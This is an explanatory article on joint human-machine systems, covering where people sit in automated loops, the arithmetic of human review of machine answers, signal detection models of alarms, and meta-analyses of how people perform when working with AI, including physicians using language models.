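# Where people are placed in automated work: joint human-machine performance and the context gap

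## What a joint human-machine system is

A joint human-machine system consists of one or more people and a machine that work toward one goal, and researchers judge its results as those of a single unit. Examples of these systems, which researchers call joint cognitive systems, are a pilot with an autopilot and a programmer with an AI model that writes code. The idea comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that specialists in ergonomics and the cognitive sciences founded in the early 1980s. According to Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), the field grew largely out of work on industrial control, particularly in nuclear power, at a time when computers were making plants more complex and badly deployed technology was leading to failures such as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

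### The loop and the person's position in it

Suppose a pump in a factory keeps shutting down. A technician opens a diagnostic program, which displays the readings it needs, such as the bearing temperature and outlet pressure. The technician measures them and types them in. The program lists possible faults in order of likelihood, with a worn bearing at the top, and shows its reasons on request. The technician either replaces the bearing or decides the program is wrong, then restarts the pump and watches whether it keeps running. David Woods (1985) described this session, apart from the pump, in *Cognitive Technologies*, using a hypothetical computer consultant. He left readers to judge how closely it resembled the AI consultants of the time.

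The session is one pass through a loop of observing a situation, judging it, choosing an action, acting and seeing the effect. If the pump stops again, the loop starts over. The loop does not specify who performs each step. Erik Hollnagel and Morten Lind, working from control theory, defined the problem of control in the same way whether a human operator, a computer or both together make the decisions. In each case, the decision-maker can change the inputs to a process and get information about its state from the outputs.

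A person's position in the loop is the set of steps that the person performs, together with the moment at which the person comes in. The factory could combine the same technician and pump with a program in quite different ways:

| Step | Program as consultant | Program as checker | Program in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Technician takes the readings that the program requests | Technician decides what to measure | Sensors feed the program |
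| Judging | Program ranks the faults | Technician names a fault, then the program flags readings that do not fit | Program detects a fault |
| Choosing | Technician accepts or rejects the answer | Technician keeps or revises the plan | Program selects a response |
| Acting | Technician repairs the pump | Technician repairs the pump | Program slows or stops the pump |
| Seeing the effect | Technician watches the pump | Technician watches the pump | Program reads the sensors while the technician watches a screen |

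The technician has a different job in each column, though a manager could truthfully report a "human in the loop" for all of them. The technician fetches data and filters answers when the program is a consultant, makes the diagnosis when it is a checker, and watches for problems when it is in control.

Usage is just as loose outside the factory. According to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), engineers first used "on the loop" for a person who could halt a system, and policymakers later adopted it to put people at a greater distance from the machine. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses it for a more active role, in which programmers build and manage the process that coding agents work in, instead of inspecting every line or leaving the agents alone. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) criticizes what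 AI practitioners usually mean by "human in the loop", which is a model that runs almost by itself and may consult a person before a final decision. Faculty in the article propose reversing the phrase, so that the AI enters a process that people run. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) also applies the phrase to people who give feedback on a model's answers during training, long before anybody relies on the model for a decision.

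The time available for a decision limits which positions a person can fill. In a 2024 discussion reported by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had never heard anyone propose that AI decide on launching nuclear weapons, or anyone object to AI intercepting incoming missiles, where the defender has to act very fast. Between these extremes are cases such as a plane on its way to bomb South Korea, when there is no time to consult a person and the AI is very sure but not certain.

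The type of machine also matters. A tool is a machine that a person directs step by step toward their own goal. An autonomous agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out its own steps. A model that suggests the next line while a programmer types is a tool. The same model works as an agent if the programmer gives it a bug report and returns an hour later to a finished change.

Hollnagel and Woods drew a related distinction in a 2005 book, which Bade (2008) reviewed in *Cognitive systems*. A machine can amplify what operators do, as an extension of the body, or it can stand between them and the process and interpret the process for them. In the second case, operators come to know the display better than the process, and their understanding may stay shallow. The pump program is closer to the second kind, because it presents the technician with a ranking of faults and the technician attends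 less to the pump itself.

### From the machine to the pair

Treating a person and a machine as one cognitive unit requires a definition of a cognitive system that can fit either. *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1983) defines such a system by how it works. It pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world for guidance. It adapts, can view a problem in more than one way, and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. It is "concept driven" as well as "data driven", meaning that it works from expectations as well as incoming signals. A thermostat does not qualify because it has a target but only one way of treating a reading, whereas a technician can see an impossible temperature and suspect the sensor.

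By this definition, people are obviously cognitive systems, and machines may be. According to the passage that John Flach (2017) quotes in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, a person and machine taken as a whole definitely are one, so the whole can qualify even if the machine does not. Woods accordingly counted the integrated system of person and machine as its own type of cognitive system, alongside the human and the artificial. In Baxter's account, a person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using an artefact is a joint system, as are two people working together. Research on automation concerns the joint systems that include a machine.

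The boundary of such a unit depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to know. For a study of diagnosis, the technician and the program make up one unit, but a study of downtime might also have to include the storekeeper who hands out bearings.

Researchers began to study the person and machine together for several reasons, one of which was dissatisfaction with how builders judged their programs. Woods proposed to define the system as person plus machine, and to call it effective when the two do better together than either could alone. The builders he criticised counted only the program as the system and called it effective if its solutions were usually correct. If people declined to use it, the builders treated that as a separate problem of user acceptance. But when a program names the right fault nine times in ten, the outcome of the tenth case depends on whether the technician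 notices the error. Woods warned that a badly coupled pair may do worse than the machine alone.

Automatic control had also changed operators' work from steering a process by hand to monitoring, planning and dealing with faults. Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer whose ideas Flach summarises, expected automatic controllers to meet situations that their designers had not anticipated. Supervisors would then have to find the problem and make up new rules on the spot, which a study of the controller alone would miss.

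Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024) give a more formal reason in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They describe a program as a finite automaton with a set S of internal states, a set I of inputs that it recognises and a set O of outputs. One rule, λ: S × I → S, gives the next state; another, δ: S × I → O, gives the output. When a person operates the program, each input is the person's response to the program's last output. The course of a session therefore depends on both the person and the program, and nobody can work it out from λ and δ alone.

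Two things can go wrong when a user enters something into the program. The entry may lie outside I, the set of inputs the program recognises, in which case the program does nothing or enters a default state. Or the program may misread the entry and enter a state that nobody planned. To rule out both, the designer must assume that the user, like an automaton, chooses from a fixed set of responses, but people interpret what they see far more variously. A current language model accepts any text, which largely removes the first problem, but it can still misread an entry.

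### Interface design and task lists

Designing a joint system overlaps with interface design, but it also involves deciding what work the person should do. Don Norman coined the term "cognitive engineering" for applying cognitive science to the construction of machines, and wanted systems that are pleasant to use. Flach contrasts this with Rasmussen's greater interest in safety, but says both men, along with Hollnagel and Woods, formulated the same challenge of making the whole cognitive system the unit of analysis. An interface designer can make the pump program's entry form quick and clear, but that doesn't settle whether the technician should spend the session filling in a form. In the hypothetical consultant that Woods analysed, the person in effect serves as an interface, carrying data from the world to the machine and solutions back.

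Making a machine easier to use can make the person and machine perform worse together. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods argue that menus and icons simplify a system only for the situations its designer anticipated. In other situations, they say, users find it hard to explore how the system works or to try a new way of working.

An older approach is to list which tasks people and machines each do better. In 1950 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts began to plan research for American air-traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and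 exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The obvious way to use it seems to be to give each function to whichever side does it better.

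The group cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and machines have since taken over much of what the list credited to people, including pattern recognition. Updating the list would not answer the main objection, though. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that dividing work by comparative ability cannot improve coordination, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought the more pressing question was how people and automation can get along together.

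The lists rest on what Hollnagel and Dekker call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take a person's place without changing anything else. They write that it holds only where the parts of a system do not interact and do not wear. Their example comes from a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to prepare the display before each operation by plugging in the cables, labelling the channels, zeroing the sensors, assigning the channels to a window with a fixed scale, and calling up that window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, though they had to rebuild it every time. A list that assigns blood pressure measurement to the machine leaves out this work.

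Fitts and colleagues had found such an effect in 1951, when they reported wide dissatisfaction with the new boards on which control centres tracked flights. In most centres the layout kept the assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. Assistants could no longer help with many important parts of the job and learned little of it by being there, so the authorities might have to set up special schools. Similarly, handing diagnosis to the program in the factory gives the technician the new task of judging the program's diagnoses, with less practice at making them. In *Ironies of Automation*, which engineers still cite, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the general point that automation may expand the problems with the human operator that it was meant to eliminate.

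Still, somebody has to decide whether the technician or a sensor reads the temperature, and every working system contains thousands of such decisions. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou call this division a core activity of the discipline. They argue that the list has survived sixty years of heavy criticism because of its merits as a theory, including its plausibility and explanatory adequacy.

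Their defence explains why designers keep using the list, but it is not evidence that pairs arranged by the list perform better. The objection is not a reason to have the technician do sums that the program does instantly. Comparing abilities is a reasonable way to make a first division of the work, provided that someone then watches the pair at work and is ready to change the division.

### Three claims to test

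*AI: Where in the Loop Should Humans Go?* (2025), an essay by the reliability engineer Fred Hebert, brings together three claims from cognitive systems engineering that bear on today's AI. Hebert judged the products on sale at the time and set aside forecasts of better models. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so the claims also need checking against newer systems.

- Performance belongs to the pair. Hebert looks at the overall performance of the joint system, and holds that it "really matters" where in the loop people are. The claim would fail if the separate scores of person and machine were enough to predict the joint result under any arrangement.
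- A machine built to act alone may serve badly as a tool. Hebert compares the mismatch to riding a bicycle with a joystick. Evidence that the machine with the best solo score regularly makes the best partner as well would count against this.
- A machine's model is narrower than the situation in which people use it. Hebert calls the difference the context gap: automation starts from a narrow definition of a controlled environment, whereas people start from the broad situation and narrow it down until they can solve the problem. Here the strength of the claim depends on how much of what people know has reached the machine, which varies from one workplace to the next and can change when someone connects a new source of data.

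## How a person and a machine together can do better or worse than either alone

Simple arithmetic can test the first claim, that performance is a property of the pair, but the test needs a baseline. Researchers who report that a pair did "better" may mean better than the person alone or better than the stronger of the two partners.

Augmentation means that a person and machine together do better than the person alone. Complementarity means that they do better than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call complementarity synergy and define it in terms of accuracy. A pair with a strong machine can easily achieve augmentation without complementarity. In one of the clinical datasets they analysed, clinicians watched endoscopy videos and judged the risk of bleeding. Clinicians were right 73% of the time by themselves,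 a simulated AI was right 83% of the time, and clinicians who saw the AI's answer before making a final decision were right 78% of the time. A researcher who compared only clinicians with and without the AI would correctly report a gain of five points, but using the AI's answers alone would have produced a gain of ten.

The right comparison depends on whether the machine could do the job alone. If a clinician will make the decision anyway, augmentation is a sensible test of whether to use the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) adds the terms impairment, for when the machine's help makes the person worse, and automation, for when the machine should decide alone. On accuracy, the bleeding dataset is an example of augmentation and also supports automation.

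A person working with a machine can do better than the person alone, which is called augmentation, without any skill at combining judgments. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a coin-flip rule for yes-or-no questions. If the person and the machine agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a coin decides. The pair's accuracy is then the average of the two. A person who is right 70% of the time, with a machine that is right 93% of the time, would reach 81.5%, which is much better than the person alone but still much worse than the machine alone. When Bartlett and McCarley tested people with a 93% reliable aid, the results came closest to the two least efficient of the seven rules they compared.

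### When review by a person helps

A common arrangement has the machine answer first and a person check every answer. Let the machine be right with probability m. Let f be the probability that the person wrongly overturns a right answer, and c the probability that the person catches a wrong answer and corrects it. The pair can end up right in two ways. Either the machine was right and the person left the answer alone, with probability m(1 − f), or the machine was wrong and the person fixed it, with probability (1 − m)c. So:

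joint accuracy = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c

Subtracting m gives the change that the person makes, (1 − m)c − mf. Review beats the machine alone only if mf is less than (1 − m)c.

If a machine is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer overturns 5% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, the pair does slightly worse than the machine alone. Out of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 900 right. The reviewer wrongly overturns 45 of those and corrects 40 of the other 100, which leaves 895 right, or 89.5%. To improve on the machine while still correcting 40% of its wrong answers, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 4.4% of its right ones.

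The requirement gets stricter as machines improve, because the reviewer raises accuracy only if c/f is greater than m/(1 − m). At 90% machine accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely, so with c still at 40%, f would have to be under about 0.4%. A reviewer who kept overturning 5% of right answers would lower accuracy from 99% to about 94.5%.

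The same accounting applies when no person is involved. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses it for methods that replace the answer chosen by majority vote. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of cases. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

Some real reviewers resemble the one in the example. In the largest dataset that Campagner and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips, first alone and then with an AI tool's answer. The counts imply that the endoscopists ended up wrong on 5.5% of the cases the tool had right, and right on 42% of the cases it had wrong. But the tool was right only 73% of the time, so there were many more errors to catch than in the example. The pair reached 80%, which beat both the tool and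 the endoscopists alone (77%), so this was complementarity. A reviewer with nearly the same f and c can therefore improve on a mediocre machine but lower the accuracy of a good one.

The formula treats f and c as given, but checking also takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013, dating from the late 1980s) describes a hypothetical user who is right 60% of the time unaided and an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice without being able to tell good from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time for the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone.

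If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the score rises to 66%, which is augmentation without complementarity. The user can do better still by deciding whether to use the aid before seeing its advice. Suppose the user can correctly predict 70% of the time whether they would solve a problem unaided, and uses the aid's answer only when they expect to fail. If deciding takes no time and the user and the aid succeed independently of each other, the pair scores about 74%, more than either scores alone.

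### The same machine with the person on selected cases

The machine can also choose which cases go to a person. Suppose the machine, which is right on 90% of all cases, flags the 20% it is least sure of. It is right on 60% of the flagged cases and 97.5% of the rest. A person decides the flagged cases and never sees the others.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Machine alone | Person is right on 80% of flagged cases | Person is right on 60% of flagged cases |
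|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged | 120 right | 160 right | 120 right |
| 800 not flagged | 780 right | 780 right | 780 right |
| Total | 90% | 94% | 90% |

The machine is as accurate as before, but the pair's accuracy rises from 89.5% to 94%. Even the reviewer from the first arrangement would help here if f and c stayed the same on the harder cases. Checking only the flagged answers, that reviewer would spoil 6 of the 120 right ones and correct 32 of the 80 wrong ones, bringing the pair to 92.6%. Keeping the reviewer away from the 780 answers that are almost certainly right prevents most of the errors the reviewer would introduce.

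The gain depends on how well the person does on the flagged cases, which an overall score can hide. A scan that is blurred for the machine may be blurred for the radiologist too. If the radiologist's accuracy on the flagged cases is 60%, the pair does no better than the machine alone, and below 60% it does worse.

The pair's accuracy also depends on which cases the machine flags. If it flagged 20% of cases at random, it would be right on 90% of the flagged cases, and a person who got 80% of them right would bring the pair down to 88%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the pairs outperformed their better member. No flagging system catches every error, though. In the example, the machine is wrong on 20 of the 800 cases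 that nobody checks, so even a person who made no mistakes could not lift the pair above 98%.

### A machine and a person deciding in series

The quantities f and c move together, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more errors and also spoils more right answers. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates a reviewer's suspicion from their skill.

In signal detection theory, an observer decides whether a signal is present from noisy evidence. The evidence tends to be stronger when there is a signal, but the distributions of evidence with and without a signal overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the means of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the strength of evidence at which the observer starts to answer "yes". An observer with d′ = 0 is guessing. If half of all cases contain a signal, an unbiased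 observer with d′ = 1 is right about 69% of the time.

Woods pointed out that the theory also fits a person who filters a machine's answers, with the machine's errors as the signal. On yes-or-no questions, where overturning a wrong answer makes it right, c is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer detects, and f is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer with c = 40% and f = 5% has a d′ of about 1.4. Suppose this reviewer keeps the same skill but uses the best criterion for a machine that is right 90% of the time. That criterion is to overturn an answer only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right. Then f falls to about 1.1% and c to about 19%, and the pair is right 90.9% of the time, so the reviewer now helps slightly by intervening less. With a machine that is right 99% of the time,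 the best criterion is so strict that the gain is practically zero.

In cockpits and control rooms, a machine often makes the first decision and a person makes the second. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and a human monitor, each watching its own noisy channel, with the two channels partially correlated. The automated monitor sounds an alarm, and the person then examines the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. Designers usually choose the alarm setting that gives the automated monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, because joint performance is very sensitive to how the setting interacts with the person's monitoring strategy. They concluded that designers could improve joint performance a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

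Robinson and Sorkin, also in 1985, described how the person should respond to the alarm. In their contingent criterion model, as Bartlett and McCarley explain it, the person uses a lenient criterion after an alarm and a strict one after silence, so they need less evidence to report an event when the alarm has sounded. The more reliable the alarm, the further apart the two criteria should be. Experiments have shown that people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

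Even with ideal criteria, the gains can be small. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the best possible result when the aid answers only yes or no and its information is independent of the person's. If both have d′ = 1, the pair can reach about 1.3, which raises accuracy from 69% to 74%. If the aid has d′ = 2 and the person has d′ = 1, the pair can reach at most 2.06, which is roughly one percentage point more accurate than the aid alone.

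Pairing a person with a machine helps most when the two perform about equally well. When one is much better, small mistakes in how much the person trusts the machine can outweigh the possible gain. A person who relies too much on a weak machine can do worse than they would alone. If the machine is strong, a person who relies on it too little does worse than the machine would by itself.

The person's task is especially hard when the event is rare. Suppose a monitor checks pumps and 1% of the checks involve a real fault. The monitor detects 95% of real faults and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy pumps. In 10,000 checks, the alarm goes off for 95 of the 100 faults and 495 of the 9,900 healthy pumps, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

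The contingent criterion model gives the technician's best response to the monitor. When missing a fault is as bad as stopping a healthy pump, the technician should confirm a fault after an alarm only if their own evidence is at least five times as likely with a fault as without one. Without an alarm, that evidence must be about 1,900 times as likely, so the technician will almost never find the five faults that the monitor missed.

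*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that only a small proportion of collision warnings in cars come before a real collision, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the alarms in some air-traffic control systems may be false. Designers usually make alarms sensitive because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, but operators may start to ignore an alarm that is often false.

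False alarms are not always harmful. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots did better with an alarm that gave four false alerts for every miss. About half of the encounters were real conflicts, so the pilots' alarms were right far more often than the pump monitor's would be.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The flagging arrangement works because the flags contain information about where the machine goes wrong. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what a pair can guarantee without information of this kind. Their theorem covers questions with two possible answers, 0 and 1, where the aim is to get as many right as possible. Two or more agents each give a probability that the answer is 1. Every agent is calibrated, which means that among the cases to which an agent gives probability p, the answer really is 1 in a fraction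 p of them. A collaboration strategy is a deterministic rule that takes only these probabilities and returns 0 or 1. The theorem uses two definitions:

- A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting with calibrated agents.
- A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always returns the rounded probability of one particular agent, whenever all the agents' probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must return the same answer every time.

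According to the theorem, every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent are all unreliable, meaning that each does worse than every agent in some setting.

Peng and colleagues' proof constructs such settings, and a small version of one shows what goes wrong. A technician and a program each estimate the probability that a pump has a worn bearing, and the pair follows whoever is more confident. There are 17 pumps of three types:

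| Type | Pumps | Bearing worn? | Technician's estimate | Program's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| B | 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| C | 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |

The technician cannot tell type A from type B. Two of the five pumps of these types have worn bearings, so the technician's 40% estimate is calibrated. The program cannot tell type A from type C. Twelve of the 15 pumps of these types have worn bearings, so its 80% estimate is calibrated too. On type A the program is more confident, so the pair follows it and is wrong. The pair and the program each get 14 of the 17 pumps right, while the technician alone gets 15. If we add another 17 pumps on which the technician and the program swap roles, each gets 29 of the 34 right alone, and the pair gets 28.

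Each partner's estimate is accurate by itself, but the bearing is never worn when one partner gives 40% and the other gives 80%. A pair that had kept records of past cases would know this and could get all 34 right. The most useful way around the theorem is to learn how the partners' predictions, taken together, relate to the true answers, as researchers do when they train a model to defer to a person on certain kinds of cases.

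Peng and colleagues identify two other ways that combining judgments can improve accuracy. The first is to combine judges whose errors are independent. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine will err independently. The second is to use one partner's certainty. A calibrated agent is always right when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a pair can safely let one partner decide everything except the cases on which the other is certain. A probability of 95% doesn't give the same guarantee, because the agent will sometimes be wrong.

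The theorem shows that a bad setting exists for every truly collaborative strategy, but not how common such settings are. It does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, and it does not hold for every way of scoring. With squared error, averaging the probabilities always does at least as well as the worst agent. The strategy uses only the probabilities, so the theorem leaves out the information a technician gets by going to the pump and listening to the bearing.

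### Why the partners' errors have to differ

In the pump example, the technician and the program never make a mistake on the same pump, yet the pair does worse than either does alone. Making mistakes on different cases is therefore not enough to ensure complementarity.

A pair that keeps every answer on which both partners agree can be right only if at least one partner is. If the person fails on every case that the machine gets wrong, c is zero and review can only do harm. For Lehner and colleagues' aid, which was right 70% of the time, and user, who was right 60% of the time, the highest possible score is 70% if the user is right only where the aid is also right. It is 88% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they never fail together. How close the pair gets to that limit depends on how well it settles disagreements. The user who accepted advice at random reached only 55%.

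Campagner and colleagues proved that a pair that keeps the answers it agrees on achieves complementarity if and only if two conditions hold. When the two disagree and the final decision follows the person, the person must be right more often than not, and the same must be true of the machine when the decision follows the machine. If the machine is the more accurate partner, the first condition is enough by itself and is equivalent to mf < (1 − m)c.

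People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the machine both gave, so the final answer can be right even when both were wrong at first. In a small study of spinal X-rays in the same paper, orthopaedists and an AI both started out wrong in 14 of 288 decisions, and the final answer was right in 10 of those. But in 16 other decisions, the orthopaedists abandoned an answer that both had right.

Shared evidence makes a person and a machine err on the same cases, and it makes the machine's advice harder to use. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who believes the machine's predictions have at least some correlation with the truth but doesn't know how much. If the machine's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, the person can find a rule that is guaranteed to improve on working alone. Byun and Wilder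 call this complementarity, though by the definitions above it is augmentation.

If the person's and the machine's errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when the person's own estimates are noisy enough, or the machine good enough, to make up for the correlation. Byun and Wilder found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Prompting the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

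People may also count shared evidence twice. Suppose a vibration reading makes a worn bearing four times as likely as a sound one, and the technician and the program both rely on it. The correct probability that the bearing is worn is 80%. If the technician treats the program's answer as independent confirmation, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Amin and colleagues built this mistake into a model of a person advised by a machine. When what the two know overlaps little, the person benefits even from a weak machine. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes the person worse, and only a better one lets the pair do better than either alone. In both cases, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better alone, unless people get better at using its advice. With high overlap, one of them should always work alone, the person while the machine is weak and the machine once it is strong.

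## What experiments have found when people work with AI

In the average experiment, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, showed this for the systems of the early 2020s by pooling 106 experiments. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers their search returned, 74 qualified, and these contained 370 separate comparisons.

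The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If g is 0.5, one group scored on average half a standard deviation higher than the other.

Pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. They fell short of the better partner by 0.23, a small one. The typical pair therefore achieved augmentation without complementarity. Pairs did much better or worse than this average depending on the task and on which partner was stronger:

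| Comparisons | Pair against the better partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, which supplied about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, so the gain of 0.19 on these tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

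Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide between a person and a machine. A person making an image can supply the idea and leave the machine to fill in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned sub-tasks to each partner in advance. Those pairs outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.22 on average, but with only four comparisons, that could be chance.

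Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more than the type of task. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so together they did better than either did separately.

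This explanation is a hypothesis, and the arithmetic of review would produce some of the same pattern without it.

The comparison with the better partner is slightly biased against pairs. Vaccaro and colleagues took whichever partner scored higher in the same experiment, and when two partners are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. This bias cannot explain a gap as wide as the one on hotel reviews. Publication bias would probably make pairs look better, since Vaccaro and colleagues expected journals to favour studies that found gains. A bigger limitation is that real differences between the experiments, rather than sampling error, account for nearly 98% of the variation in the results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

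### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it predates current models. The same three researchers have since built a replacement that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). On a schedule, a pipeline of AI agents searches for new papers, screens and reads them, extracts the numbers and recalculates the averages. By 26 October 2026 it had covered 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

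The results are close to the old ones. Pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Removing outlying experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20. On average, better models have not made people and machines complementary.

The two averages are based on very different amounts of evidence. The new analysis required papers to report results for people alone and people with AI, but not for the AI alone. About 9% of the comparisons (171) come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% cannot show whether people with AI did better than the AI alone.

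When pairs divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks, they did better compared with both people alone and whichever partner was better alone. This supports the 2024 suggestion with far more data. The finding is still a correlation, and because Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, it may reflect other differences between the experiments. They did not correct for the number of features they tried, and they call for controlled experiments. Pairs also gained more over people alone when the AI explained its answers, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations.

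AI agents can misread papers, and the checks on the pipeline were modest. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked further samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis also excludes papers that have not passed peer review, so it will always lag behind the newest models.

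### Physicians with language models

Several medical trials have measured how well a language model performs without a physician. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with or without GPT-4 in addition to their usual digital resources. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, expert raters scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

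These physicians gained almost nothing from using an AI that could score 92% on its own. Goh and colleagues proposed several explanations, including poor prompts, attachment to a first diagnosis, and a habit of dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any of them.

Later trials have found more benefit from pairing physicians with AI, though the pairs still have not clearly outperformed AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care decisions than physicians without it, but took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they formed their own, but neither arrangement proved better than the AI alone.

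In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and reached a similar conclusion. In studies that compared clinicians alone, AI alone and clinicians with AI, the combination did not always beat AI alone. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Documentation quality improved, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26–36%.

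These results don't show where the model's advantage is lost. To find out, researchers need to compare what the model told the physician with what the physician then did. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues made this comparison in a trial they ran in April 2026 and added to a later version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They gave 101 American generalist physicians cases adapted from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. They could use references and internet search but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two.

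The researchers scored the plans against lists of possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. At least two specialists and one other physician had rated every action for benefit and harm. A plan lost points for including harmful actions and for leaving out useful ones, with heavier penalties for more serious harm. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but many AI systems working alone scored higher than physicians with that access.

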